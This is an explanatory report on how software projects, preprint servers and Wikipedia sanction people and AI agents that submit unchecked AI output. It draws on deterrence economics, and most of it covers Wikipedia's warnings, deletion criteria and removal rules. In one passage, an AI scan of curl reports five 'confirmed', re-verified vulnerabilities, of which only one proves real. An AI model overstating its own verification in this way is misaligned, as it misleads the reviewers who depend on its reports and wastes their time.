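# Strike-based sanctions for people and AI agents that submit unverified AI output

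## What is a strike regime, and what counts as unverified AI output?

Online encyclopedias, open-source software projects, preprint servers and content platforms accept work from strangers and rely on a limited number of reviewers, often volunteers, to decide what stays. A language model can now write a plausible article, patch or bug report in seconds, but a person needs minutes or hours to read it, test it and look up its references. This report uses "venue" for any shared resource that accepts submissions. Many venues of the kinds listed above have begun to penalise people who submit AI output without checking it, with anything from a warning to a permanent ban. A venue runs a strike regime if it records each violation and bases the penalty on that record.

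### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

*Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by Daniel Stenberg, describes the work of checking security reports for curl, the data-transfer program he founded, which runs in billions of phones, cars and servers. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes for as long as three hours, so a report took between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. About 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 described a genuine vulnerability. Even at 1.5 person-hours per report, the team spent about 30 person-hours for each genuine vulnerability. Stenberg put the share of "AI slop", the common name for low-quality AI output in quantity, at about 20% of submissions. Most of the worthless reports did not look machine-made, though he suspected that many of those also came from a model.

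Other projects have the same complaint. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, read the AI rules of 67 prominent open-source projects. Maintainers, the people who review contributions and decide what goes in, most consistently worried that AI-assisted code would create a review bottleneck. A plausible pull request (a proposed change to a project) now takes almost no effort to produce, while the effort of reviewing it has stayed high or risen. Polish used to be a rough sign of care, but maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, described some AI-assisted submissions as neat, well formatted and incapable of doing anything they were claimed to do.

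Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for traces of this in 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues (bug reports and requests) from 294 widely used repositories, covering January 2023 to December 2025. They fitted a time-series model to the first two years and used it to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed. They estimated the effect as the difference between the forecast and the actual 2025 data.

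| Contributors | Extra pull requests per week | Volume against forecast | Share merged against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 520 | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Recurring | 497 | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| One-time | 25 | +5.84% | −18.18% |

The drop is large for one-time contributors. The forecast implies that projects would have merged about half of their pull requests in 2025, but projects merged about four in ten.

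The direction of the changes is clear, but their sizes are less certain. Nearly all the extra pull requests came from repeat contributors. Kibana, a single large project, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That rise equals about a third of the excess across all 294 repositories, though the comparison is loose because the rise is a year-on-year change and the excess is measured against a forecast. The share of pull requests merged also fell less overall than in either group, which would be unlikely if the overall figure were a plain average of the two. The mismatch is presumably due to each series having its own forecast.

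Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI, had no comparison group and cannot rule out the effects of other changes in 2025. They removed accounts with bot markers, so their counts omit any AI agents that work under such accounts. AI agents are systems that take actions, such as opening a pull request, with little or no human approval. Issues fell 8% below the forecast, although the researchers had expected the opposite. But a placebo test with a false start date of January 2024 also gave significant effects for issues, so that trend probably began earlier. The pull-request results passed the same test.

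More recent counts show a steeper rise. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. They found a handful a month until the summer of 2025 and more than 300 a month in May, June and July 2026. Two projects accounted for 42% of the 1,786 cases. Labelling pull requests as slop is also fairly new, so the rise reflects both more bad submissions and more willingness to label them.

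### What counts as unverified

Unverified AI output is text, code or references that an AI model generated and someone submitted without a competent check. LLVM, a large compiler project, lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it during review. LLVM calls submissions that skip this review "extractive" because they make maintainers do the design and review work.

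Reading the output may not be enough to verify it. In the debate over the draft rule, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, one participant admitted that they used AI when they felt lazy, didn't know how to do something, or had a large rewrite to do, and that in each case they were a worse judge of the result.

A model's own check does not count as verification either. In May 2026 curl received a scan by Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, with a note that the analysis had re-verified each one against the source code. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the security team spent hours on the findings and was left with one vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

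AI output is unverified if the submitter did not check it, even if it happens to be correct. Checked output can still contain errors, and reviewers see only the output, so they have to infer whether the submitter checked it. This makes a failure to verify hard to prove.

Using AI is separate from submitting unverified AI output. By May 2026 curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that their quality was higher than ever, but the team was under more strain than at any time in the project's history. Strikes cannot relieve this load, because a researcher who sends a sound report has broken no rule. In November curl also received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service it had signed up for. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers took days to assess them and found 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary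 bugs, 3 non-bugs and one report that described the problem backwards. Some venues do penalise AI use itself. Of the 67 projects that Yang and colleagues studied, 14 mainly treat AI-generated material as inadmissible, on grounds such as uncertain copyright, so contributors to those projects cannot make it acceptable by checking it carefully.

People can verify AI output without disclosing that they used AI. For example, a programmer who tests a model-written patch line by line but omits the label LLVM expects breaks a disclosure rule even though the output is verified. Raskin and colleagues found disclosure in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged, though they have no matching figure for unflagged ones.

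An honest error is one that remains despite a real check. An author who opens every cited paper but miscopies one page number has made an honest error, whether a person or an AI drafted the sentence.

Deliberate fraud requires an intent to deceive. One example is putting a scientist's name on a paper without telling them, which the scientific director of the preprint server arXiv called major academic misconduct in an interview with CERN Courier (2026). People who submit unverified output often have no such intent. Stenberg thought many of the people who sent curl worthless reports sincerely believed they were helping.

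### Seven features of a strike regime

A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards a heavier penalty. Under escalating sanctions, the penalty grows with each strike, for example from a warning to a suspension to a permanent ban. Under a one-strike rule, the first proven violation brings the full penalty.

Many sanctions don't involve strikes. For example, LLVM maintainers answer a bad pull request with a standard request for changes, may label it "extractive", and ask moderators to lock the conversation if nothing improves. Each step applies only to that submission, and the written procedure doesn't count it against the contributor's next one.

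Regimes that do keep count differ in seven respects:

- The trigger is the act that earns a strike. Among the projects Yang and colleagues describe, curl bans people who submit made-up security reports, and CPython, the main implementation of the Python language, may block people who repeatedly open unproductive AI-generated issues or pull requests.
- The standard of proof is how sure the venue must be. arXiv asks for "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output, 404 Media reports, such as references to papers that do not exist. Some maintainers in the sample of Raskin and colleagues went by the look of the thing, and in most cases they gave no reason.
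- The steps of the penalty fix what happens after one violation, two, or more. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces it, obliges online platforms to warn people who frequently post manifestly illegal content and then to suspend them for a reasonable period. The curl project bans fake reporters immediately.
- Expiry settles whether an old strike still counts. Without it, two careless submissions five years apart weigh as much as two in one week.
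- The recipient may be an account, a person or every co-author of a paper. When an AI agent made the submission, it may also be the operator, meaning the person or organisation that set the agent up and runs it.
- The way back may be nothing more than the passing of time. It may also lead through probation, a period after a penalty in which a person may contribute only under extra conditions. After arXiv's one-year suspension, for instance, an author may have to show peer-reviewed work first.
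- An appeal reopens the question of whether a violation took place. Probation takes that as settled, so it is no remedy for someone who writes stiff, formulaic prose without any AI and gets a strike for it.

A venue's choice on one feature limits its choices on others. Its standard of proof matters much more if it bans people at the first strike. If it acts on a maintainer's hunch, it should keep the first penalty light or make appeals easy.

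### What a sanction can achieve

Wikipedia's blocking policy allows blocking an editor to prevent damage, deter further disruptive behaviour or encourage more productive editing, but not to punish or retaliate. The three permitted aims correspond to incapacitation, deterrence and teaching, and a sanction can also signal a norm.

Deterrence relies on the threat of a penalty. It is specific when the punished person offends less afterwards, and general when other people offend less because they know of the penalty. Both kinds work only if people think detection is likely enough, and the penalty bad enough, to make checking worth the effort. Incapacitation prevents violations by removing access, whether or not intentions change. Teaching makes a person better at checking their work. A norm signal shows everyone, including reviewers, what the venue considers acceptable.

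A sanction can do one of these well and fail at the rest, as curl's experience in 2025 illustrates. The project received its reports through HackerOne, a platform that lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report as not applicable. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg considered that threat, and outright bans, largely ineffective against newcomers. They could open another account the following week, and many more people seemed to replace each one who left. A ban therefore closed an account without incapacitating its owner, and the supply of new reporters gave no sign of general deterrence. Threats also work poorly on people who believe they are helping, since they do not think the rule applies to them. An explanation might persuade them even if a penalty would not.

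A sanction meant to teach can fail even when the contributor's next submission is better. The standard reply that LLVM provides for maintainers advises contributors to make the change smaller, simpler or more useful. A contributor can paste that advice into a model and return with a better pull request without learning anything. LLVM warns against this, and a venue that judged its sanctions by the quality of resubmissions would miss it.

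A published norm can likewise take hold with little enforcement. In the discussion of *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, one participant liked the ease of a ready-made reply but pointed out that sending it amounts to an accusation. Some reviewers would be comfortable making one and others would not, so enforcement would be uneven. Even if the volume of bad submissions never falls, the rule might still be worth having because it lets a tired reviewer decline work without arguing the principle each time. Yang and colleagues describe sanctions as an amplifier for other rules, effective only where disclosure, verification or limits on scope are already in place. They base this on their reading of policy texts and did not measure effects.

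Displacement, the movement of penalised behaviour to another venue, account, person or form, also makes a sanction's effects harder to judge. Suppose a project starts banning people and its count of bad pull requests drops by half. Contributors may have begun to check their work. The worst offenders may be banned, or may have moved to a project with no such rule. Others may have learned to delete the invented references and leftover chatbot remarks that gave them away, which would leave reviewers worse off than before. Because the count is the same in every case, someone has to track three groups to tell these explanations apart: people the venue never punished, for general deterrence; people who came back, for specific deterrence and teaching; and people who left, for displacement.

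## When would the threat of a strike make someone check AI output?

A contributor with a model-written patch can spend time checking it, or submit it unchecked and hope nobody finds a fault. The threat of a strike changes that choice only if the risk of skipping the check outweighs the time saved. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) gives the standard economic account of such decisions, in which a person offends when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Becker meant the account to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as felonies, and it extends fairly easily to careless submissions.

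### The price of skipping a check

Let c be the hours that a proper check takes, and S the loss that a strike causes the submitter, also in hours. (Becker converts punishments into money for the same reason, to put fines and prison terms on one scale.) Let q be the chance that unchecked output contains a fault reviewers could detect, and p the chance that they catch it. Skipping the check saves c hours and costs q × p × S hours on average. A submitter who goes by averages therefore checks if

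c < q × p × S

Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes 2 hours, 10% of unchecked submissions contain a detectable fault, and reviewers catch 30% of those faults. Each unchecked submission then carries a 3% risk of a strike, so S must exceed 2 ÷ 0.03, or about 67 hours, for checking to be worthwhile. A strike would have to be as bad for the submitter as losing more than a week and a half of full-time work, which is worse than most warnings.

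The formula assumes that checked work contains no detectable faults. If 2% of checked submissions still contain one, a check lowers q only from 10% to 2%, so S must exceed 2 ÷ (0.08 × 0.3), or about 83 hours. The gap between the two rates gives people a reason to check. Where reviewers strike at anything that looks machine-written, as some of the maintainers in Raskin and colleagues' sample did, careful and careless contributors face much the same risk of a strike, so a heavier penalty gives neither group a reason to check.

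Contributors can also decide not to submit. Someone who values an accepted patch at one hour of their time will not spend two hours checking it, whatever the penalty, and will drop it once S passes about 33 hours. That saves reviewers some work, but the project also loses good patches, which on these numbers could be as many as nine in ten of those dropped.

### Occasional and high-volume submitters

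Many regimes impose the heavy penalty only after several strikes. The table shows the odds of accumulating strikes for someone who never checks, assuming a 3% risk per submission and a venue that records every strike and lets them keep submitting.

| Unchecked submissions | Expected strikes | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 46% | 2% |
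| 100 | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 500 | 15 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Suppose the first two strikes bring only a warning and the third a permanent ban. A person who makes 20 unchecked submissions has a nearly even chance of getting a warning but only a 2% chance of being banned. An AI agent that makes 500 can expect 15 strikes if nobody stops it, and reaches its third strike after about 100 submissions on average.

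Free warnings also give a calculating submitter a reason to delay checking. A warning that carries no penalty is worth only the checking it lets someone skip. If each unchecked submission has a 3% risk of a strike, that is about 33 submissions, or 67 hours of checking. Skipping one more check saves 2 hours and puts those 67 hours at a 3% risk, an expected loss of at most 2 hours. There is therefore never a good reason to save the free strikes, and the sensible plan is to use up both and then start checking, provided the ban would be worse than losing 67 hours.

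An agent whose operator follows this plan uses up its free strikes in about 67 submissions and then has to check the remaining 433. Of the people who make only 20 submissions, 88% never reach a second strike, and on average about 19 of their 20 submissions go unchecked. A harsher ban would change neither figure, because it matters only to people who already have two strikes. Three-strike rules can therefore make high-volume submitters check their output, but they have little effect on people who submit only occasionally.

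This conclusion is a little too strong for contributors with a long future at a venue. *Repeat Offenders and the Theory of Deterrence* (Shavell and Polinsky, 1996) showed that a record can help to deter even a first offence, because the offender knows that any later sanction will be heavier. Similarly, if some submissions are much harder to check than others, a frequent contributor would check the easy ones and save the free strikes for the hard ones. The conclusion still holds for someone with only one or two patches to offer, who has no such future to protect.

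Careful people also accumulate strikes if they submit often. With the 2% residual fault rate, 0.6% of checked submissions get a strike, so a careful contributor can expect three strikes in 500 submissions. A venue that wants to keep such people has to let old strikes expire or judge strikes as a share of submissions.

### When a new account is cheap

The loss from a permanent ban is limited to the time it takes to come back. If it takes 10 hours to open a new account and bring it to the point where reviewers treat it normally, S is at most 10 hours. A 3% risk of losing 10 hours is an expected loss of 18 minutes, so the threat of a ban justifies only checks that take less time than that. Even if reviewers caught every detectable fault, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 10, or 1 hour, which is half the time the check takes.

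Returning after a ban is far harder for some people than for others. A maintainer with ten years of good work under one name cannot rebuild that reputation in 10 hours, while a newcomer has no reputation to lose. The threat of a ban is therefore strongest for established contributors, who need it least. This fits Stenberg's experience with newcomers at curl.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how easily replaced identities affect a whole community. Players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of players, α, leaves and newcomers take their places. Everyone can look up the history of any identifier, but players can replace their own for free.

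If players had to keep their identifiers, full cooperation would be stable, because they would punish whoever defected in the last round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. When new identifiers are free, a defector can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then one malicious player or one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

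Under a sturdier convention, newcomers cooperate while established players defect against them often enough that nobody gains by discarding a bad name and starting again. The average payoff is then close to 1 − α/(2 − α), against 1 for full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), that comes to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, and with fewer than 30% leaving each round, no equilibrium does substantially better. Honest newcomers have to lose some payoff because nobody can tell them from returning offenders.

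In the running example, dues would have to raise the time needed to get a new account from 10 hours to 67. Few people with a single patch to offer would spend that long. Friedman and Resnick found that dues which benefit established members waste less than a trial period in which newcomers play for low stakes. If that carries over to software projects, having newcomers test other people's patches would be better than confining them to trivial patches, assuming their testing is any good.

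A monetary entry fee would be simpler, but a fee high enough to deter the rich can shut out the poor. Friedman and Resnick preferred an identifier that each person can get only once in each community. An intermediary confirms the applicant's identity, then certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Other members never learn the person's name, but someone who ruins the reputation of one certified pseudonym cannot get another. Members can then distrust anyone without a certificate and treat certified newcomers well, which restores nearly full cooperation in the model.

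### Starting with a warning

The best argument for a mild first penalty is that one strike is weak evidence that someone doesn't check their work. If people make 20 submissions each and 2% of checked work still contains a detectable fault, 46% of those who never check get at least one strike, compared with 11% of those who always check. For three strikes, the figures are 2% and about 0.02%. Someone who never checks is therefore four times as likely as someone who always checks to get a first strike, and about ninety times as likely to get a third.

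Economists have found it hard to justify escalating penalties with standard models. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, reviewed the literature and found that in most of these models, penalties should stay flat or even decline. If the penalty for a first offence already matches the harm, it should deter the fifth just as well. Escalation is easier to justify when first offences may be accidents, or when repeat offending reveals a person who is harder to deter. But Emons (2007), in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, studied accidental offences and found that penalties should rise with each offence only if the gain from offending is large, and should fall if it is small. Polinsky and Rubinfeld, in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, found that fines for repeat offenders should sometimes be higher, sometimes lower and sometimes unchanged, depending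 on what offenders stand to gain.

Miceli added that forgiving a first offence and punishing the second may take fewer resources than punishing heavily from the start. Some people will offend whatever the penalty, and a heavy first penalty means spending resources to punish all of them. Suppose that a bad submission takes an hour to review, that a penalty just heavy enough to deter takes the venue four hours to document and defend, and that 30% of potential offenders are undeterrable. By Miceli's formulas, over two occasions the venue spends an average of 2.5 hours per potential offender if it forgives the first offence, and 3 hours if it punishes heavily from the start.

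But the same formulas give only 2 hours if the venue never punishes anyone, an option Miceli set aside because it would deter nobody. In general, forgiving the first offence gives a lower figure than punishing at once only when never punishing gives a lower figure than either. The argument therefore helps only a venue that has already decided, for other reasons, to have penalties. It also leaves out the main practical use of a warning, which is to tell people about a rule they did not know.

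Studies of shared resources support mild first penalties on different grounds. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that had managed common water, fish or forests under their own rules for generations tended to use graduated sanctions. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* says that rule-breakers in these communities are likely to face penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, imposed by other users or by officials who answer to them. A small fine reminds a person who usually complies of the rules, whereas a harsh fine for a single lapse in a bad year causes resentment.

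In Castellón, a Spanish irrigation district that Ostrom studied, fifteenth-century guards issued more than one fine a day, mostly for a few pennies. About two-thirds of the people they fined in a given year did not appear in the record of fines again. In the formula, p was high and S was low. The farmers also lived beside the people who watched them and could not return under a new identity.

Government regulators call the same idea the enforcement pyramid, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) made popular in *Responsive regulation*. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes how inspectors start at the wide base with persuasion and appeals to responsibility, and move up to tougher sanctions if that fails, with coercion as the last resort. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite later added a pyramid of supports, which builds on what firms already do well. For a venue, supports might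 mean faster review for contributors with a good record, who would then also have more to lose from a ban.

A pyramid of escalating sanctions works only if the regulator deals with the same party again, as it does when it inspects a factory repeatedly. Someone who contributes only once never faces the next sanction, so escalation can achieve much less at a venue where many of the bad submissions come from one-time contributors.

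### Starting with a ban

Where most offenders appear once, the first penalty is the only one most of them will face. It also has to be large if detection is rare. If reviewers catch 3% of detectable faults instead of 30%, S must exceed 667 hours, about four months of full-time work. Becker quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's rule that a punishment should be more severe the less certain it is, and agrees with it when certainty is fixed.

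Becker's own model goes further in that direction. If offenders care only about the product of probability and penalty, halving the probability and doubling the penalty leaves deterrence unchanged. Detection takes labour, so the policy that requires the least work is to catch very few people and punish them extremely hard, which has obvious appeal for a project with seven tired volunteers.

Becker also pointed out that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high, which is a reason to stop short of that extreme. Reviewers may well behave the same way. Suppose a venue triples its penalty from 67 to 200 hours, and reviewers, unwilling to end someone's access over one bad patch, report only a third as many faults. Then p falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected loss is still 2 hours, and the venue has gained nothing. Imposing a permanent ban is much harder for reviewers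 than sending LLVM's standard reply, and one participant in that debate already expected some reviewers to avoid sending the reply.

The threat is also limited when accounts are easy to replace, because a venue cannot impose a loss of 667 hours on someone who can return with 10 hours of work. A severe first penalty is most defensible where people submit under their real names, have careers that depend on access, and leave conclusive evidence, such as invented references. An issue tracker open to anonymous accounts usually meets none of these conditions.

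### Certainty and severity

The formula treats p and S as interchangeable, but research on crime suggests that they are not. Nagin's evidence review, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment. Nagin refers to apprehension deliberately, because the evidence concerns the chance of getting caught and is little help in deciding whether penalties should be automatic after that.

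Nagin considered five studies of the threat of prison convincing, and they point to quickly diminishing returns:

- A randomised trial on unpaid court fines found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.
- California's third-strike law threatened people who had two strikes with 25 years or more in prison. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a similar group who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something less. Nagin notes that the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.
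- Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- Two studies looked at young people who reached the age at which adult courts take over. Neither found a convincing fall in offending, although in one of them the young men did see jail as more likely.

The California result is the closest match to a venue's strike system. It is consistent with the prediction that people change their behaviour when they have one strike left, although the change was moderate for such a severe threat.

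The evidence on detection is stronger. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled patrols at high-crime places, and total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible before an offence, and less by investigating afterwards. He also suggests that certainty matters so much because an arrest can bring disgrace among friends and family whatever the sentence. A public finding of carelessness might work similarly on a contributor with a reputation, but would hardly affect one using a throwaway account.

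Other summaries agree about the order. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment, but it draws on Nagin's work and so adds little independent support. A review for the research company NSI (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. Speed's rank has less support. Nagin points out that researchers have studied it far less, and that even in theory its effect is ambiguous, since some people would rather get a punishment over with.

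All this evidence concerns crime, and much of it concerns prison, so it applies only loosely to patches and preprints. Venues also impose mild penalties, and the trial on unpaid fines suggests that making a mild penalty harsher can still have an effect. Going from no penalty to a month's suspension may change behaviour more than going from a year's suspension to a lifetime ban.

Still, a venue that can raise p should probably do that first. If software looked up every cited reference and caught every invented one, p for that kind of fault would rise from 0.3 to 1, and the loss needed to make a 2-hour check worthwhile would fall from 67 hours to 20. An announced check at submission would also be visible beforehand, like a police patrol.

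### Where the calculation breaks down

The model describes someone who knows they are taking a risk. Their behaviour depends on what they believe q, p and S to be, and these beliefs can be far from the true values.

Many people who submit unverified output believe they have checked it. They may have read it through and found it convincing, or asked the model to review its own work. Suppose such a person puts q, the chance of a detectable fault, at one in a thousand when it is really one in ten. A proper 2-hour check would seem worthwhile to them only if the penalty S exceeded 6,667 hours, more than three years of full-time work. No realistic penalty is that large. Showing them the faults in their last submission might persuade them to check, because it corrects their estimate of q.

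People who have never read the rules act as if S were zero, so raising it does not change their behavior. The National Institute of Justice says tougher sentencing laws fail to deter partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. First-time contributors to a software project have even less reason to know its policy on AI. A notice on the submission form would reach more of them than a policy page. Some will still click past it, and an agent may fill in the form without its operator seeing the notice.

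## How does Wikipedia sanction unreviewed AI text?

English Wikipedia sanctions people who add unreviewed AI text with the same warnings, blocks and bans it used against disruptive editors long before language models existed. Since August 2025, its volunteers have also adopted rules that let editors get AI-written pages deleted quickly and, under some conditions, remove a person's earlier contributions without reviewing each one.

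### Warnings, blocks and bans

A person who adds unreviewed AI text usually first gets a warning on their talk page, a public page where any editor can leave messages. The standard warnings come in numbered levels, from a friendly note to a final warning. Under the 2024 version of Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators (volunteers with extra powers) should give people who act in good faith a reasonable chance to learn the rules and adjust before blocking them. They can block an account without warning if it exists only to vandalise or advertise.

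A block stops an account or internet address from editing. Blocks for disruptive behaviour typically last from one to a few days, or longer if the person persists. An indefinite block has no end date, but administrators can lift it once the person commits to following the rules. A partial block covers up to ten named pages or a whole class of pages, so an editor might be unable to edit articles but still be able to suggest changes on the articles' talk pages.

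A ban is a formal prohibition that administrators may enforce with a block. The community usually imposes bans by consensus. According to Wikipedia's banning policy, the discussion must stay open for at least 24 hours, or normally 72 hours for a ban from the whole site. A topic ban bars an editor from a subject wherever it comes up. For example, an editor banned from the topic of weather may edit the article on California but not its section on climate.

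Wikipedia has a similar ban for AI. Its information page on large language models describes editors who do competent work unaided but keep making bad edits with AI, despite sincere efforts. The community may forbid them to use AI while letting them continue to edit. This fits the problem well, but other editors can enforce the ban only by looking for traces of AI in the banned editor's text.

Wikipedia's official view is that blocks are meant to prevent damage, not to punish. The length of a block should therefore reflect how likely the person is to repeat the behaviour. If they have clearly stopped, a block that was justified earlier may no longer be. Administrators should not impose a very short block just to add an entry to someone's record.

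The record still matters, because administrators consider past behaviour when they set the length of a block. In 2012 the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that settles the hardest disputes, decided that people who repeat misconduct after a sanction may face increasingly severe ones. But no rule fixes how many warnings come before a block. A fixed three-strike rule gives people a reason to use up their warnings before they start checking AI text, whereas Wikipedia editors can't be sure how many warnings they will get.

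An administrator can also lift a block on conditions that the person accepts, such as a topic ban or a limit of one account. If the original block was for a year or less, the conditions must end within a year. If it was longer or indefinite, they do not need an end date. Anyone who breaks the conditions risks another block.

### From unreviewed pages to all AI text

Deleting a Wikipedia article usually takes a week of discussion. In August 2025, editors adopted a new criterion for speedy deletion, G15, which lets an administrator delete AI-written pages without that discussion. It was titled "LLM-generated pages without human review" (an LLM is a large language model). *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, written by volunteers who find and repair AI text, explains that G15 covers pages that could only plausibly have come from a language model and that nobody can reasonably have reviewed.

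404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes two kinds of evidence for speedy deletion. These are text in which the chatbot addresses its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or "as a large language model", and clearly wrong citations, such as those to sources that do not exist. Both suggest that the submitter used AI and did not check its output, because anyone who had read the page would have deleted the chatbot's remark, and anyone who had looked up the source would have failed to find it. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing says that stylistic signs, such as inflated claims of importance and a promotional tone, are not enough for speedy deletion.

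This evidence is enough to identify only the most careless submissions. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and scholars write for Wikipedia, ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through an AI detector. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the detector flagged 178, or about 6%. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, meaning the source did not support it. Readers cannot see this fault without opening the source. Cleaning up the articles took more work than creating them had.

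The next rule, which became a guideline on 24 November 2025 according to Willison (2025), was that editors should not use a language model to generate new articles from scratch. It did not mention AI text in existing articles, and many editors saw it as a placeholder.

On 20 March 2026 they replaced it with a much broader one. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits the use of these models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

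- Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and may adopt some of them after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. They must know that language well enough to confirm the translation, and Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* adds that they should check the original article's sources.

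The information page limits the first exception to spelling, punctuation and small repairs such as splitting an overlong sentence, and it classes any fundamental rephrasing as rewriting. The page is not a policy or guideline, so an editor could reasonably argue for a wider reading. Editors may also ask a model for an outline or criticism of a draft, because the ban does not cover indirect use.

Editors voted 40 to 2 for the rule, according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) gives no tally but describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, which is consistent with 42 votes. That is a small group to make a rule for all of English Wikipedia. A later decision about the main page involved 89 people, and *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) called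 it a relatively local consensus given how many people see that page.

Under the March guideline, editors also need more than stylistic or linguistic signs to justify a sanction, because some people naturally write like a language model. They should consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's core content policies and look at the person's other recent edits.

In August 2026 editors also changed the speedy-deletion criterion. It now covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and includes more technical indicators, though the editor who closed the discussion noted that it had not settled how to treat code and templates. The new title leaves out human review, so administrators who apply it as worded could delete a page whose author had checked every source but left unmistakable traces of AI in the text. Within a year, Wikipedia went from acting against unchecked AI text to prohibiting nearly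 all AI text in articles, checked or not.

### Removing earlier work

Blocking an editor does not remove the text they have already added. If they had put AI text into 200 articles, other volunteers would otherwise have to check all 200. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which was in force by June 2026, lets volunteers undo a whole series of the person's edits without reviewing each one. They may also propose deleting articles to which nobody else has contributed much.

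The guideline requires one of four grounds:

- An administrator has blocked the editor for using AI. A partial block is enough.
- The editor is inactive, which means that they have made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days.
- The editor discloses that they used AI and agrees to a clean-up.
- Editors on a noticeboard, a public page for discussing problems, agree that removal is appropriate.

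Two further conditions apply. If a block is still in force, the person must have had enough time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal or discussion of the block may be under way. The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. Volunteers therefore must work out when the person began using AI. They can rule out almost anything from before 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

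Someone who still edits one article a week counts as inactive, though they may well be available to answer questions. The guideline does not require a block or even a warning in their case. Their main protection is that whoever removes the text should link to a public discussion that clearly justifies the removal.

A volunteer who wants a whole article deleted first checks that its creator is the only significant contributor, then places a notice at the top. If the notice is still there after five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the requirements and deletes the article. Volunteers can propose the same article for this kind of deletion more than once, whereas Wikipedia's ordinary proposed deletion allows only one attempt.

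Any editor can object to a removal, but whoever restores the text takes responsibility for it. They must closely review all of the text and its sources, decide whether it belongs in the article, and rewrite any parts that have an unsuitable tone or may violate copyright. If an article is deleted, anyone can ask an administrator to restore it on the same terms. People who repeatedly restore text that breaks the rules are likely to face sanctions themselves.

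The guideline therefore shifts the work of checking AI text from those who want to remove it to those who want to keep it. This reduces reviewers' workload, but accurate text is deleted along with false text unless someone checks it.

Wikipedia already let anyone undo edits that a person made in violation of a block or ban. Presumptive removal extends to edits made before any sanction, and in some cases before Wikipedia had any rule on AI text. The reason given in the guideline is that AI text often violates core content policies, such as the requirement that readers can check every claim against a published source. Those policies already applied when the person made the edits.

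Removing past work could also deter some people whom a ban alone would not. In the previous section's example, checking was worthwhile only if a person stood to lose about 67 hours from a strike, but someone who could return under a new account lost only 10. Suppose that they also value each earlier contribution at one hour. Losing 57 contributions would raise the total loss to 67 hours, and a new account would not restore them. The deterrent would grow with the amount of text a person has added, so it would be very weak for someone with a single article. It also depends on people knowing about the rule and caring whether their text survives.

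### The argument over the ban

Supporters of the March ban argue that almost nobody reviews AI text well enough. If they are right, a rule that allowed reviewed AI text would let in a lot of text that people wrongly believed they had reviewed properly. According to the information page, this happens when someone spot-checks a few statements, sees no problems and accepts the rest. Even if 90% of the text is sound, the remaining 10% is a serious problem for an encyclopedia.

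Wiki Education's results partly support this view. People left many false citations in AI text, but the results don't show how many of those people had tried to check it. The detector may also have missed articles whose writers had thoroughly reworked the text, and those may have been checked most carefully.

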